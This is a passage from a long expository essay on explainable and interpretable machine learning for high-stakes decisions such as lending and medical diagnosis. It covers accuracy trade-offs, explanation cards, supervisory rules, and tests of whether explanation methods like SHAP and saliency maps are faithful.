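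Results elsewhere were less favourable. In *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026), XGBoost clearly beat a model made of single-feature curves on 12 of 14 datasets for predicting a quantity and on 5 of 10 for predicting a category. A new interpretable model, which lets one feature's effect depend on others, typically closed about a third of the gap.

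How much accuracy an organisation gives up also depends on what it means by "interpretable". The EBMs in the first of these comparisons had an average of 2,278 components on the real datasets, far more than the seven or so rules that people can follow at once. A bank could still state exactly how one applicant's score arose, because the score uses only one value from each curve, but a supervisor who wanted to understand the whole model would have much more to read. The study's own compact models had no more than about 140 components, but their AUC was 0.6 to 1.4 percentage points lower than that of the most accurate methods. Even short models can mislead their readers, and *The Allure of Simplicity* (Grote, 2023) cites research in which people struggled to spot errors in quite simple ones.

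These results support Rudin's claim that interpretable models need not be less accurate, but they don't show that interpretability never reduces accuracy. There is also no single interpretable method that a bank can simply adopt. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets and found no stable ranking for predicting categories, such as whether a borrower will default. Methods that searched for very compact models also took much longer to train.

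Rudin suggests two rules. The stricter one would ban a black box from certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performs equally well. The milder one would require any organisation that introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task. The milder rule looks more workable because two models rarely perform exactly equally, and a regulator that knows how much their accuracy differs can decide whether the difference matters.

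The gap may also change. *TabAbax* (2026) reports that by November 2026, tabular foundation models led the TabArena rankings. Developers train these models in advance so that they can make predictions from new tables. The leading one won 95% of its comparisons with other methods. A close match between an EBM and LightGBM doesn't show that an EBM can perform as well as these newer models. Researchers are trying to make the new models interpretable too, and *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) does so by linking each prediction to past cases.

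### Tasks that no simple model does well

Rudin's advice is harder to follow for images, language and genetic data. Babic and Cohen point out that a model using such data may take in millions of values, and that a single pixel means nothing on its own. For images, Rudin proposes a neural network that compares parts of a picture with typical examples from its training. It might identify a bird as a sparrow because the head and throat resemble those of sparrows it has seen, and these comparisons are part of the calculation that produces the answer. She reports that such networks are about as accurate as the networks they were adapted from. Grote considers this kind of partial interpretability more promising for medicine than very simple models, which may not be feasible for reading scans.

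Babic and Cohen oppose a general ban on opaque models because it would hold back useful technology. They tentatively support a ban where democratic freedoms or fair procedures are at stake. A court deciding bail might then have to use something like Rudin's list, while a hospital could keep an opaque model for reading scans.

The problem is hardest to solve for language models. In *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, Leonelli (2026) shares Rudin's doubts about post-hoc methods but notes that nobody can replace a language model with a decision tree. Leonelli's Glassbox Framework instead uses the language model for reading and writing and a Bayesian network for reasoning. A Bayesian network is a diagram whose arrows show which variables depend on which, with probabilities attached to each variable. The probability of any combination of values is the product of P(xᵢ | parents of xᵢ) over all the variables,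 where the parents of xᵢ are the variables whose arrows point to it.

Leonelli illustrates the idea with a decision about welfare benefits. Experts and officials first agree on the network, including its variables, such as employment, income, residency and past contributions. A language model reads the claimant's documents and proposes a value for each variable. The network checks whether the values fit together, and if they don't, the language model looks again. The network then calculates the probabilities, and a language model puts the result into plain words. The claimant can dispute a particular step, such as how the network links part-time work to eligibility. Someone who disputes a LIME explanation, by contrast, is disputing an approximation of the model, and the office can reply that the model itself works differently.

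The framework is a design that nobody has yet shown to work at scale. Leonelli lists several unsolved problems, including how to turn a language model's reading of a document into probabilities the network can use, and when to stop having the model reread the document. The language models at either end are also opaque. If the first misreads a payslip, the network will calculate correctly from a false income, and if the second misstates the result, the claimant will get a false explanation of a sound calculation. The benefits office would have to check the inputs against the documents and the final text against the network's record.

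### Testing the system instead of explaining it

Krishnan (2020), in *Against Interpretability*, doubts that interpretability should be the goal. She argues that the word has no precise meaning when people apply it to algorithms, and that they usually want interpretability as a means to something else, such as justifying a decision or preventing discrimination. Demanding interpretability needlessly excludes any other ways to achieve those ends. She also distinguishes causes from justifications. Pedeferri's (2021) summary of her paper quotes her comparison with a person who, when asked why they gave an answer, describes how their neurons are firing. Krishnan doesn't claim to have shown that people should abandon the concept of interpretability.

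Grote describes an argument by the philosopher Alex John London that doctors rightly prescribe drugs whose workings nobody fully understands, because trials have shown that the drugs help. On this view, AI systems should meet the same standard. A hospital would randomly assign patients to care with or without the system, then compare their health. Health is a better measure than diagnostic accuracy because a more accurate diagnosis doesn't always lead to better treatment.

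Other evidence can supplement trials. Grote also discusses Durán and Jongsma's proposal to judge a system by validation, tests of its robustness, its record in use and expert knowledge. *Trust in AI* (2022) compares this to patients who check their pulse at first and gradually learn to rely on their pacemaker without studying its circuits. Afroogh and colleagues want qualified experts to check a system's predictions against established knowledge and real outcomes, and to certify its performance. They would still let developers use post-hoc methods to find faults.

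A bank could begin with error rates for different groups. Suppose that 1,000 applicants in each of two groups would have repaid a loan, and that the bank refused 100 of them in one group and 200 in the other. Its rates of wrongful refusal are 10% and 20%, and a regulator can compare them without knowing how the model works. These rates are hard to obtain, however, because a bank never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. To estimate them, it would have to lend to a random sample of applicants below its cut-off and accept the extra losses.

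Testing also has to continue after the system goes into use. The results of a drug trial often hold for similar patients elsewhere, but Grote notes that an AI system can fail at another hospital in the same city if the equipment or the patients differ. One system for detecting diabetic eye disease outperformed specialists during development, but at a hospital in Thailand, poor lighting produced many images that it couldn't grade. A company's own test results may also be too favourable. *Beyond Explainability*, Hackstadt's opinion piece on medical AI, cites a 2021 investigation of a widely known model for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The model performed worse than its maker had claimed, and it relied partly on signs that doctors already suspected sepsis, such as an order for a sepsis test.

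Tests of this kind are more useful to a regulator than to an applicant. As Grote points out, good overall performance doesn't establish that a system is reliable in an individual case. Even if the bank's model is right about 98% of applicants, the applicant whose debt the clerk recorded as £40,000 instead of £4,000 can't tell from that figure that they are among the other 2%. A supporter of testing could reply that the applicant needs a copy of their data and a fresh review, neither of which requires an explanation of the model. That is a fair answer when the form has ten entries, but when the bank holds hundreds of items about each person, the applicant also needs to know which ones affected the decision.

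Explanations can also reveal faults that good test results hide. *The crucial role of explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) in improving health care management* argues that performance figures alone can't guarantee that a system is fair and reliable. Grote cites a study of models that detected Covid-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy, but many of the models relied on text printed on the image or the position of the patient's shoulders. A test at another hospital might have shown that accuracy fell, but not why. Grote thinks saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affected the output, are useful for catching glaring faults like these. In a similar case, a network had picked up the word "portable" on X-rays. Even Rudin says that an interpretable model "or even an explainable model" would have revealed that fault.

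Developers can use imperfect explanations in this way because they can test them. If a saliency map points to the printed text, they can remove the text and run the model again, and if the explanation was wrong, they have lost an afternoon. An applicant who receives a false explanation cannot run such a test and may spend months disputing the wrong thing.

### What explanations can show about discrimination

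Vale, El-Sharif and Ali (2022), in *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) post-hoc explainability methods*, examined whether explanations could provide the evidence that European non-discrimination law requires. El-Sharif's summary (2022) gives the legal definitions. Direct discrimination occurs when a protected group is treated less favourably because of a criterion that refers to a prohibited ground, such as sex. Indirect discrimination occurs when a seemingly neutral criterion puts the group at a disadvantage. Both involve comparing how the protected group fares with how others fare.

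A post-hoc explanation usually describes which inputs affected a decision without comparing outcomes between groups, so it can be accurate and still miss indirect discrimination. Suppose a bank's model uses postcodes and has no access to race. A feature attribution may correctly give race a value of zero even though the bank refuses 30% of applicants from one ethnic group and 15% of everyone else.

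Explanations are also weak evidence that a model doesn't discriminate directly. Vale and colleagues point out that post-hoc methods only approximate the model, that LIME's random sampling can make its results unstable, and that some methods wrongly assume that features are independent. If such a method finds no sign that a model uses sex, it may have missed it. Vale and colleagues conclude that explanations are often useful but can't be the only guarantee of fair outcomes.

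An interpretable model solves part of the problem. Anyone can see that Rudin's list uses sex, because the first rule applies only to men. But reading the list doesn't show how often it wrongly predicts an arrest for members of each ethnic group. Age and criminal history were correlated with race in all the datasets Rudin worked with, so a list that doesn't use race could still affect groups very differently. Checking for this requires comparing error rates across groups, as it would for a black box.

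Error rates aren't enough either, because a claimant must also connect the disadvantage to a criterion. If the bank refuses one group twice as often, the cause could be the postcode, the length of employment or a combination of features. A court can look for the cause directly in an interpretable model. If the model is a black box, a post-hoc explanation might suggest the postcode, and an expert with access could then retrain the model without postcodes to see whether the difference in refusals shrank.

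## The view that explanation methods must first be validated for a stated use

Supporters of a third view would require tests before anyone uses an explanation as evidence. For example, an expert could test an explanation of the bank's model by retraining the model without postcodes before a court relies on the explanation. These supporters accept much of what the critics say about the faults of post-hoc methods, but they conclude that people should test the methods for each use and drop only those that fail.

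Supporters of this view treat an explanation like an instrument reading. A court can rely on a breathalyser because technicians have checked its readings against gas with a known alcohol content. The check covers one quantity, over a certain range, for a device in a certain condition, and technicians repeat it after a repair. A SHAP value is also a number that a procedure produces, so supporters want evidence that it measures what people take it to measure.

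### What validation has to establish

In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), all at the Physikalisch-Technische Bundesanstalt, Germany's national measurement institute, set out a programme for this kind of testing. They mainly object that developers design an algorithm first, look for uses afterwards, and rarely state which conclusions its output supports. LIME is one of their examples. Ribeiro and colleagues never defined which features LIME should highlight, so any feature it highlights counts as important and no test could show that it was wrong.

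Haufe and colleagues would start with the people who need the information. A regulator may want to know whether a hiring model gives undue weight to sex or race. A doctor may want to know whether a clinical model relies on features with no biological relevance, while a developer may only want to know which unused features to delete. No current method can answer all three questions, so researchers should turn each one into a precise problem, with a criterion for a correct answer, and design a method to solve it. They should then analyse mathematically whether the method meets the criterion and test it on data for which they know the answer, before working on other qualities such as robustness.

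A counterfactual is simple to test by checking whether the model accepts the altered application. A claim such as "debt was the main reason" is harder to test, because the bank must first decide what "main" means. It could mean that clearing the debt would raise the score more than any other single change, or that debt has the largest SHAP value, and the two definitions can select different features.

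Nobody knows the correct explanation of a hospital's model trained on real data, so researchers create data in which they have planted the answer. Haufe and colleagues describe brain scans with artificial lesions, and pictures in which the colour of one part of an object indicates its category. A bank could similarly train 40 versions of its model, 20 of which use race. If SHAP flagged race in 18 of those 20 and in only one of the others, a supervisor would know that it misses about one such model in ten and seldom raises a false alarm.

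Such a result holds only for models and applicants like those in the test. Haufe and colleagues acknowledge that artificial data can't reproduce every real situation, and they want mathematical analysis to cover some of what it misses. Analysis can also show that a question can't be answered from the available data. They cite a proof that recourse in general requires complete knowledge of how the features influence one another, which people rarely have. Without this knowledge, a lender can still tell an applicant which changes to the application would lead its model to accept it, but it can't promise that taking a second job will produce those changes.

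Someone also has to repeat the validation tests whenever the bank retrains its model, because the explanation method may work less well on the new model. For instance, the new model may combine features in more complicated ways.

Current practice falls well short of these demands. In *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) had a language model answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each of 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. By this count, 77% of the papers proposed a new method, but only 11% formally defined what an explanation was supposed to achieve. The researchers agreed with 88% of the 25 answers they checked, so the percentages are rough, but such errors could not explain so large a difference.

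They also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods. Eighteen had chosen their method partly because it was easy to implement or well documented, and ten because rigorous research supported it. Eight had either not evaluated faithfulness or assumed it, and 15 did not know how to check the quality of an explanation. Even so, 26 found the explanations at least moderately helpful. The sample is small, and people who liked the methods may have been more willing to respond. Only three respondents named regulatory compliance as a goal, so the survey provides little evidence about the explanations banks give to applicants or supervisors.

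In their survey, Moshkovitz and colleagues, who include Rudin, still prefer interpretable models where they are feasible. For models with no interpretable equivalent, they want papers on post-hoc methods to define their goal precisely, make claims that an experiment could refute, and test faithfulness in a way that fits the goal. They also want papers to name a real use and evaluate the method with its intended users. One objection is that deep learning advanced for years before anyone had a theory of it, so explanation methods might do the same. Moshkovitz and colleagues reply that deep learning had a clear measure of progress, because researchers could see predictions improve, whereas explanation research has none.

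### Tests with and without people

*Towards a Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) distinguishes three levels of evaluation. In an application-grounded test, experts do their real job. A bank might plant errors in old loan files and see whether its complaint handlers find more of them with explanations than without. A human-grounded test gives lay people a simpler task, such as using an explanation to predict whether a higher income would change the result. A functionally grounded test involves no people. The bank could run 10,000 altered applications through its model and count how many of the counterfactual explanations were right.

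An explanation method can pass at one level and fail at another. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine highlights that help users even though they have nothing to do with how the model works. Such highlights could pass the test with complaint handlers. An accurate explanation that nobody understands would pass the bank's computer test but fail with applicants. A bank that wants people to be able to contest its decisions therefore needs evidence that its explanations are accurate and that people can use them. Moshkovitz and colleagues add that tests with people should measure how well participants perform a task, not whether they find the explanation satisfying.

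### An explanation card for a refused loan

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) propose in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* that organisations attach a card to each explanation. The card lists the conclusions a person may draw from the explanation, the conditions under which they hold, and the conclusions to avoid. Whoever supplies the explanation would then be responsible for stating these limits, which users currently have to work out for themselves.

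To show why applicants need this, Günther and colleagues imagine a 32-year-old with an income of $50,000 and an account balance of $4,000. The bank refuses her a loan and tells her to raise the balance to $14,000. She plans to earn a little more, save $5,000 a year and apply again at 34. Her plan assumes that a balance above $14,000 would also be acceptable and that the advice will still hold when she is two years older. She may also assume that the bank gives similar people the same advice. The counterfactual doesn't guarantee any of this, because it describes only one altered application. If the model is complicated, the bank could refuse her again because her balance is slightly higher than $14,000 or because she is older.

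Günther and colleagues built a card from the South German Credit data, a set of loan records with amounts in Deutsche Marks (DM), Germany's currency before the euro. The model refused an applicant who had no savings. The table shows what the bank would tell this applicant and what it would have to prove. Here f is the decision function, t is the cut-off, x₀ is the real application and x_C is the altered one.

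| Statement on the card | What the bank must prove |
|---|---|
| To get the loan, open a savings account and build up savings of 100 DM (the counterfactual). | The model accepts the altered application: f(x_C) ≥ t. |
| Saving more than 100 DM does no harm (monotonicity). | The model still accepts the application however much the savings rise: f(x + λe) ≥ t for every λ ≥ 0, where e stands for one unit of savings and x for any application the advice covers. |
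| The advice holds as long as you don't open a checking account. Your housing and other loans make no difference (stability of the counterfactual). | The model accepts every application within stated limits around x_C. |
| Similar applicants under 26.5 years old, with no checking account and savings below 100 DM, get the same refusal and the same advice (stability around the input). | Within stated limits around x₀, the model refuses every application as it stands and accepts it after the same change: f(x) < t ≤ f(x + x_C − x₀). |

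The card also includes a warning that a new job or another dependant could change the result. The condition about checking accounts is especially useful because few applicants would guess that opening one could make them lose the loan. Another card, for a model that predicts income, has a similarly unexpected condition. Its recommendation for someone with a bachelor's degree is to get a master's and work 32 hours a week instead of 25, but this holds only if the person doesn't go beyond a master's. Without the card, most people would assume that a doctorate was at least as good.

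Each kind of stability has mathematical as well as practical value, because Günther and colleagues prove that a counterfactual with neither kind is uninformative in the sense of their 2025 paper. But the region where the advice holds can be too small to be useful. Advice that holds only for savings between 100 and 101 DM is mathematically stable but almost worthless to the applicant, so the card gives the region's limits.

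The proofs were easy because the model was a decision tree. Each question in a tree sets a limit on one feature, such as savings above or below 100 DM, and the answers lead to an end point where the tree accepts or refuses. The limits along the path to the altered application's end point define a region in which the tree accepts everyone. If they include no upper limit on savings, extra savings alone can't turn the acceptance into a refusal. To find the applicants who would get the same advice, Günther and colleagues shifted this region back by the recommended change and kept the part that overlapped with the real application's region of refusal.

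Rudin would also have the bank use a model like a decision tree without any post-hoc explanation. The loan card is therefore an example of a good card, but it doesn't show that a bank could produce one for a model that nobody can read. For a neural network, the bank might have to test a sample of applications from the region its claim covers. If the model accepted all of 3,000 applications drawn at random from that region, the bank could be 95% confident that the model would refuse fewer than one in 1,000 such applications. This is good evidence but weaker than the proof for the tree, and the card should make that difference clear.

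### A card for a heart diagnosis

Günther and colleagues also designed a card for SHAP, whose values are easier to misread than a counterfactual. They imagine a doctor using a model to predict heart disease in a 43-year-old patient. The patient's SHAP value for age is −0.22, meaning that age lowers the predicted risk. A plot of many patients shows the doctor that SHAP values for age rise as patients get older, reaching about zero at 53. This seems to imply that the model would give this patient a higher risk at 53.

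That conclusion can be wrong. In one example, the SHAP values in the plot rose with age, but the predicted risk fell when Günther and colleagues raised only the age in the patient's record. The prediction depends on the sum of the SHAP values for all features, and changing the age can also change the other values, such as the one for chest pain during exercise. The plot shows only the values for age, so it matches the change in the prediction exactly only if the model is additive, meaning it adds up a separate contribution from each feature.

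Few complicated models are additive overall, but many may be nearly additive among similar patients. Günther and colleagues prove a bound on how far a model can be from additive in such a group. If each of the d features has a SHAP value whose average remaining variance is at most ε once the feature's own value is known, an additive model can match the original among those patients with a mean squared error of at most d²ε. With ten features, the bound is 100ε, so it is useful only if the remaining variance is very small.

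Günther and colleagues produce the card from the 50 patients most similar to a given patient. The highest and lowest values among them define the region the card covers, which in one example includes men aged 29 to 62 with a resting blood pressure of 112 to 160. They plot these patients' SHAP values for age and fit a curve. They also vary the age in each patient's record, keep everything else fixed, and mark the largest and smallest resulting changes in the prediction with two dotted lines. The doctor can treat the curve as roughly the effect of age on the prediction if the lines are close together, but not if they are far apart.

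With the same model, a set of 100 small decision trees, the lines were close together for one patient and far apart for another. Certifying SHAP in general, or even for this model, would have misled one of the two doctors, which is a strong reason to check individual explanations as well as methods. Even then, the lines cover only the patients whose records Günther and colleagues varied, and another patient in the same region could fall outside them.

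So far, the cards have passed only tests without human participants. Günther and colleagues leave it to future studies to determine which conclusions users draw from explanations and whether the cards prevent wrong ones. They expect lay people to find the counterfactual card easier than the SHAP card, and they hope someone will design a simpler card for SHAP.

They also think cards could help companies comply with the EU's AI Act. Article 13 requires the provider of a high-risk system to give deployers the information they need to interpret its output, and the SHAP card would give a doctor some of that information. A bank could use a provider's card to prepare the explanation it must give applicants under Article 86. This would suit a bank that bought its model, because it may not have enough access to work out the regions itself.

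However, neither article mentions cards or requires anyone to test an explanation, and a provider could probably comply by doing less. Article 13 is also among the postponed requirements, and for AI built into certain regulated products it doesn't apply until August 2028. European standards bodies are still drafting the technical standards for these requirements. Once the EU has published references to the standards, providers who follow them will be presumed to comply, so the standards could still introduce a duty to test explanations.

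### What supervisors already require

For years, financial supervisors have required banks to validate their models, but they have paid less attention to the methods that explain those models. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues found that only a few national authorities had issued specific guidance on managing model risk, and that much of this guidance did not mention explainability.

Canada's new *Guideline E-23*, from the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), gives explainability more attention than most rules do. It applies to all federally regulated financial institutions from 1 May 2027. Developers must set explainability requirements that suit the model's purpose, and independent reviewers should check whether the level of explainability is right for the intended use. A change to the algorithm, its parameters or its data should prompt a new review. OSFI added guidance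 on explainability throughout the guideline after institutions asked for more during the consultation.

The Canadian approach resembles the demands for a stated use and for retesting. But reviewers are asked to judge whether there is enough explanation, not whether the explanation is true. A reviewer could approve a model with clear, detailed SHAP values without testing them, because the guideline does not explicitly require such a test.

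The Federal Reserve and other American regulators ask for less in their April 2026 guidance, which doesn't call for banks to validate the interpretability measures they use to check models. The guidance sets no enforceable standards, excludes generative AI and AI agents, and is mainly relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, also withdrew an older handbook with its *Model Risk Management* (2026). According to Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, that handbook had called for a decision on whether a hard-to-evaluate model was explainable enough for its use. The regulators said they planned to ask for information about how banks use AI, so they may return to the question.

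In *SS1/23* (2023), the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, sets out five principles for managing model risk. The principles apply to firms permitted to calculate their capital requirements with their own models. Under the PRA's *LIAF01/26* (2026), these firms must also use the principles to assess how they manage their stress-test models. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues report that the PRA counts poor explainability as a source of complexity, which can raise a model's risk rating and bring closer scrutiny of the model. They report no British requirement to test the explanation method.

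Pérez-Cruz and colleagues want authorities to require either inherently explainable models or "sufficiently informative explainability techniques" for critical decisions. They suggest using several techniques for a complex model, since one may not be enough. They would also let banks use a model that falls slightly short of the explainability standard if it clearly performs better than simpler ones. The bank would then need safeguards such as frequent tests of whether the model's outputs are consistent, human oversight and automatic mechanisms that stop the model in extreme conditions. They list inaccuracy and instability among the known limits of explanation techniques, but they don't propose a test that a technique must pass before a bank relies on it.

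The principle closest to the validation view is "explanation accuracy", from *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021) by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It means that an explanation should correctly reflect why the system produced its output or how it works. NIST distinguishes this from the accuracy of the decision. The principle is voluntary and doesn't specify a test or a pass mark. Haufe and colleagues make a similar criticism of other frameworks, including guidelines from the World Health Organization and a preliminary German standard on explainability, which they consider too abstract to guide the use of explanations in a particular case.

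Among the texts covered here, the only explicit expectation that lenders be able to validate a post-hoc explanation appears in a footnote to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's 2022 circular, which is non-binding guidance. The banking rules may cover more than their drafters intended. OSFI defines a model as a technique that processes data to generate results, and the American guidance refers to complex quantitative methods that turn data into estimates. LIME matches both descriptions because it fits a linear model to thousands of scores. On a literal reading, a bank that relies on LIME should validate it as a model in its own right. A supervisor could adopt this reading without writing a new rule, but banks have little reason to adopt it on their own.

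### What validation costs

Some validation tests take far more time and work than others. Testing a SHAP card for a model with ten features might require the provider to try 20 values of each feature for 50 patients. An ordinary computer can produce those 10,000 predictions quickly for most models of this kind. A study with complaint handlers could take months, and the bank might retrain the model before the results came in. Moshkovitz and colleagues suspect that cost and delay help explain why only 11% of the papers in their review included a user study.

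Moshkovitz and colleagues suggest testing with people first to learn which automatic measures predict success at a particular task. For example, a bank might find that its complaint handlers detect more errors when small changes to an application don't change the explanation. It could then measure this stability after each retraining without repeating the whole study. This would be much cheaper, but the bank would still need to check from time to time that the measure predicted how well people did. The researchers accept that automatic measures can't fully replace tests with people.

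Compliance costs also affect who gets credit. Bauer, Franke and colleagues (2026) warn in *Institutionalizing Explainability in Credit Scoring*, a policy letter from the Leibniz Institute for Financial Research SAFE, that unpredictable disclosure duties favour lenders with large compliance departments. Other lenders may simplify their models or avoid borderline applicants. People with short credit histories could then find it harder to get credit, because complex models can sometimes find evidence that these applicants are good risks. Clear validation requirements would reduce the uncertainty, but compliance would be no less expensive.

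If an interpretable model would predict almost as well, validating explanations of the black box may cost more than its extra accuracy is worth, in which case the bank should use the interpretable model. Paying for validation is easier to justify for medical images and language, where the simple alternatives are weaker. Interpretable models still need some testing, since Haufe and colleagues show that people can misread even a linear model's weights if they don't know how its features are related.

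### Who decides what counts as correct

Testing an explanation method is useful only if the criterion matches the conclusion people will draw from the explanations. A bank that chooses its own criterion can choose one that is easy to meet. For example, it could show that SHAP values add up to the model's score, which they do by design, and announce that it has validated its explanations. Haufe and colleagues note that researchers can likewise make their own method look good by picking a favourable measure of faithfulness.

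Haufe and colleagues admit that nobody can prove mathematically that a criterion captures what people need. They recommend interviews, questionnaires and panels in which people from different professions agree on a criterion. This is sensible, but the result depends on who is on the panel. Bankers and engineers might settle for explanations that help them find faults in the model, while a consumer organisation would want to know whether applicants could use them to prove a mistake.

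Researchers who agree that explanation methods need validation still use different criteria. Haufe and colleagues want a feature attribution method to mark a feature as important only if it is statistically associated with the real outcome, such as repayment. They treat this as necessary for several common uses of explanations, and they criticise popular methods for giving weight to features that only help the model correct for something else. Günther and colleagues' cards concern only the model's behaviour. Suppose the bank's model uses age to adjust its reading of income, although age on its own has no association with repayment. An explanation that marked age as important would fail Haufe and colleagues' criterion. But if changing the age would have changed the decision, an applicant who suspects age discrimination needs to know that.

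Neither criterion is right for every purpose, so the choice must depend on how the explanations will be used. When they serve a legal right, the bank shouldn't make that choice alone. The CJEU has held that explanations must let people contest automated decisions, and a regulator could set concrete tests for that purpose. For example, it could require a lender's explanations to reveal a certain share of planted data errors. The regulator would have to decide what share was enough, and therefore how many undetected mistakes applicants should bear.

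### Who checks the provider's card

Explanation cards shift responsibility to the provider, which has the most to hide. The provider knows the model, calculates the regions and writes the card, and an applicant can't tell a careful card from a careless or dishonest one. A card may even make a false explanation more convincing, because precise limits such as "younger than 26.5" look carefully calculated.

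Bauer and colleagues want an independent intermediary to do this work. Their policy letter develops the earlier idea of a trusted body between consumers and scoring companies. They worry that two explanation methods, or one method with different background data, can give different reasons for the same refusal. A lender could then pick the one that puts responsibility on the borrower or hides the influence of a sensitive characteristic. Most applicants can't check this, and supervisors can't examine every case.

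Bauer and colleagues propose that a public authority accredit intermediaries before they can operate, after examining their competence, independence and data security. The researchers prefer accreditation to lawsuits over bad work because courts have no stable technical standard for judging an explanation. An intermediary could not certify the explanations of a model it had helped a client design. The authority would look more closely at any intermediary that earned most of its fees from a few large clients, since it might hesitate to give them bad news.

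The intermediary would write separate reports for consumers and supervisors. A refused applicant would learn which features contributed to the decision and what realistic changes could have led to a different one, and the report would state clearly how uncertain this was. The supervisor would learn about the whole model, including which features it relies on most, how stable the explanations are and how different groups fare. Both reports would follow a standard format, and the intermediary would have to disclose which methods it chose, which would make it harder to select a convenient explanation.

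To do this, the intermediary needs access to the model and often to the data behind it. Bauer and colleagues would keep both in a secure environment with strict access controls and a record of every use. Data protection law may also prevent companies that collected personal data to assess credit from reusing it to produce explanations. Bauer and colleagues ask regulators to clarify when such reuse is lawful. The lender would remain accountable for its decisions and would have to use the intermediary's findings when handling complaints and managing its models.

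The proposal is stronger on independence than on testing. Bauer and colleagues warn that compulsory certification can become a mere licence to do business if its testing standards are weak, but they don't specify how accurate an explanation must be before an applicant receives it. The cards could provide part of that standard, because they contain claims that an intermediary can try to disprove. If a bank claims its model accepts every application within certain limits, the intermediary can test the model on random applications within those limits, and a single refusal would prove the card wrong.

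## Whether tests can show that an explanation reflects the model's decision process

A feature attribution is harder to test than the claims on an explanation card. If SHAP gives an applicant's debt a value of −0.25, no single run of the model can confirm the number, and nobody has a list of the model's true reasons to compare it with. Researchers therefore test faithfulness indirectly. They randomize the model's parameters to see whether the explanation changes, delete the features it marks as important, or train a model on data constructed so that they know the correct explanation in advance. The best-known experiments date from 2018 to 2022 and used image classifiers. Other researchers soon disputed many of the results, and work from 2026 examines the tests as closely as the explanations.

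### Scrambling the model

An explanation of a model should at least depend on the model. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether saliency maps do. They replaced the learned weights of trained image networks with random numbers, layer by layer from the output, and compared the new map with the original after each step. In a separate test, they trained a network on images with shuffled labels until it had memorised them, then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

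Maps from two methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, hardly changed even when every weight was random. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, a filter that traces outlines without using a trained model. A doctor who saw the outline of a bone in such a map might wrongly conclude that the network had examined the bone. GradCAM passed the test, and so did plain gradients, which measure how much the score responds to a tiny change in each pixel. Integrated gradients, a method that adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one, gave mixed results. The signs of its values changed almost at once, but people could still make out the bird after several layers had been randomized. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) repeated the test and found that every method that leaves the gradients unmodified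 responded to the random weights.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argued that a method could fail the test because of the images used. Most showed one centred object. An untrained network may respond to that object because there is little else in the image, and a trained network should respond to it too, so even a perfect method could produce similar maps for both. They therefore designed tasks in which the correct map had to differ between networks that had learned the task and networks that had not. In one task, each image combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determined the label. Guided Backpropagation highlighted only the espresso for the trained network, but both photographs for networks that had not learned the task. It passed on these tasks as clearly as plain gradients did.

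Bad explanations can also score well on the test, as Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) showed in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. The test counts low similarity between the maps before and after scrambling as success, and two maps of random noise have almost no similarity. Binder and colleagues also explained why a faithful map should stay partly the same. If the early layers of a network don't respond to the surface of a lake, no later layer can use it, so the lake should stay unmarked however much the later layers are scrambled. In their comparison, Guided Backpropagation did worse than plain gradients when they scrambled the network, but much better when they covered parts of the image and measured the change in the network's output score.

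Neither critique rejects the basic requirement. A method whose output never changes, whatever the model and the task, can't reveal anything about the model. But passing the test shows only that the explanation depends on the model in some way, which is also true of many bad explanations. A pass would mean particularly little for a loan model explained with LIME or SHAP. Both methods calculate their values from the model's scores, so the values would almost always change if the bank scrambled the model's weights.

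### Deleting and keeping features

A more demanding test compares the explanation with what the model does when a tester alters the input. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) discusses three such measures that other researchers proposed in 2019 and 2020. In the formulas below, s is the model's score for the output, x is the original input, φ is the list of attributions, I is the amount by which the tester lowers each feature, and R is the set of features that the explanation selects.

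| Measure | Formula | Better when |
|---|---|---|
| Infidelity: how badly the attributions predict changes in the score | Mean of (φᵀI − [s(x) − s(x − I)])² over the changes tried | Lower |
| Sufficiency: how much of the score is lost with the selected features alone | s(x) − s(only R) | Lower |
| Comprehensiveness: how much of the score is lost without the selected features | s(x) − s(x without R) | Higher |

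Suppose a bank's model gives a loan file an approval score of 0.9. One explanation names the applicant's income as the main reason, and another names a guarantor's signature. The bank runs the model on each item alone and on the file with that item removed.

| Main reason given | Score with this item alone | Score without it | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2 | 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1 |
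| Guarantor's signature | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 | 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2 |

Income ranks above the signature on sufficiency but below it on comprehensiveness, and both rankings are correct. Income by itself raises the score a lot, but removing it from the full file lowers the score only a little, perhaps because the bank statements also show the applicant's salary. The signature does little by itself, but removing it lowers the score more because nothing else in the file supplies what it adds. If the cut-off were 0.75, the bank would have refused the loan without the signature but not without the income figure.

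Infidelity depends on which changes the tester tries. Each item counts as 1 if it is in the file and 0 if it isn't. An explanation that gives income 0.1 and the signature 0.2 exactly predicts how far the score falls when the bank removes either one alone, so its infidelity for those changes is zero. But if the score falls from 0.9 to 0.3 when the bank removes both, the actual fall is 0.6 and the explanation predicts only 0.3, so the squared error is 0.09.

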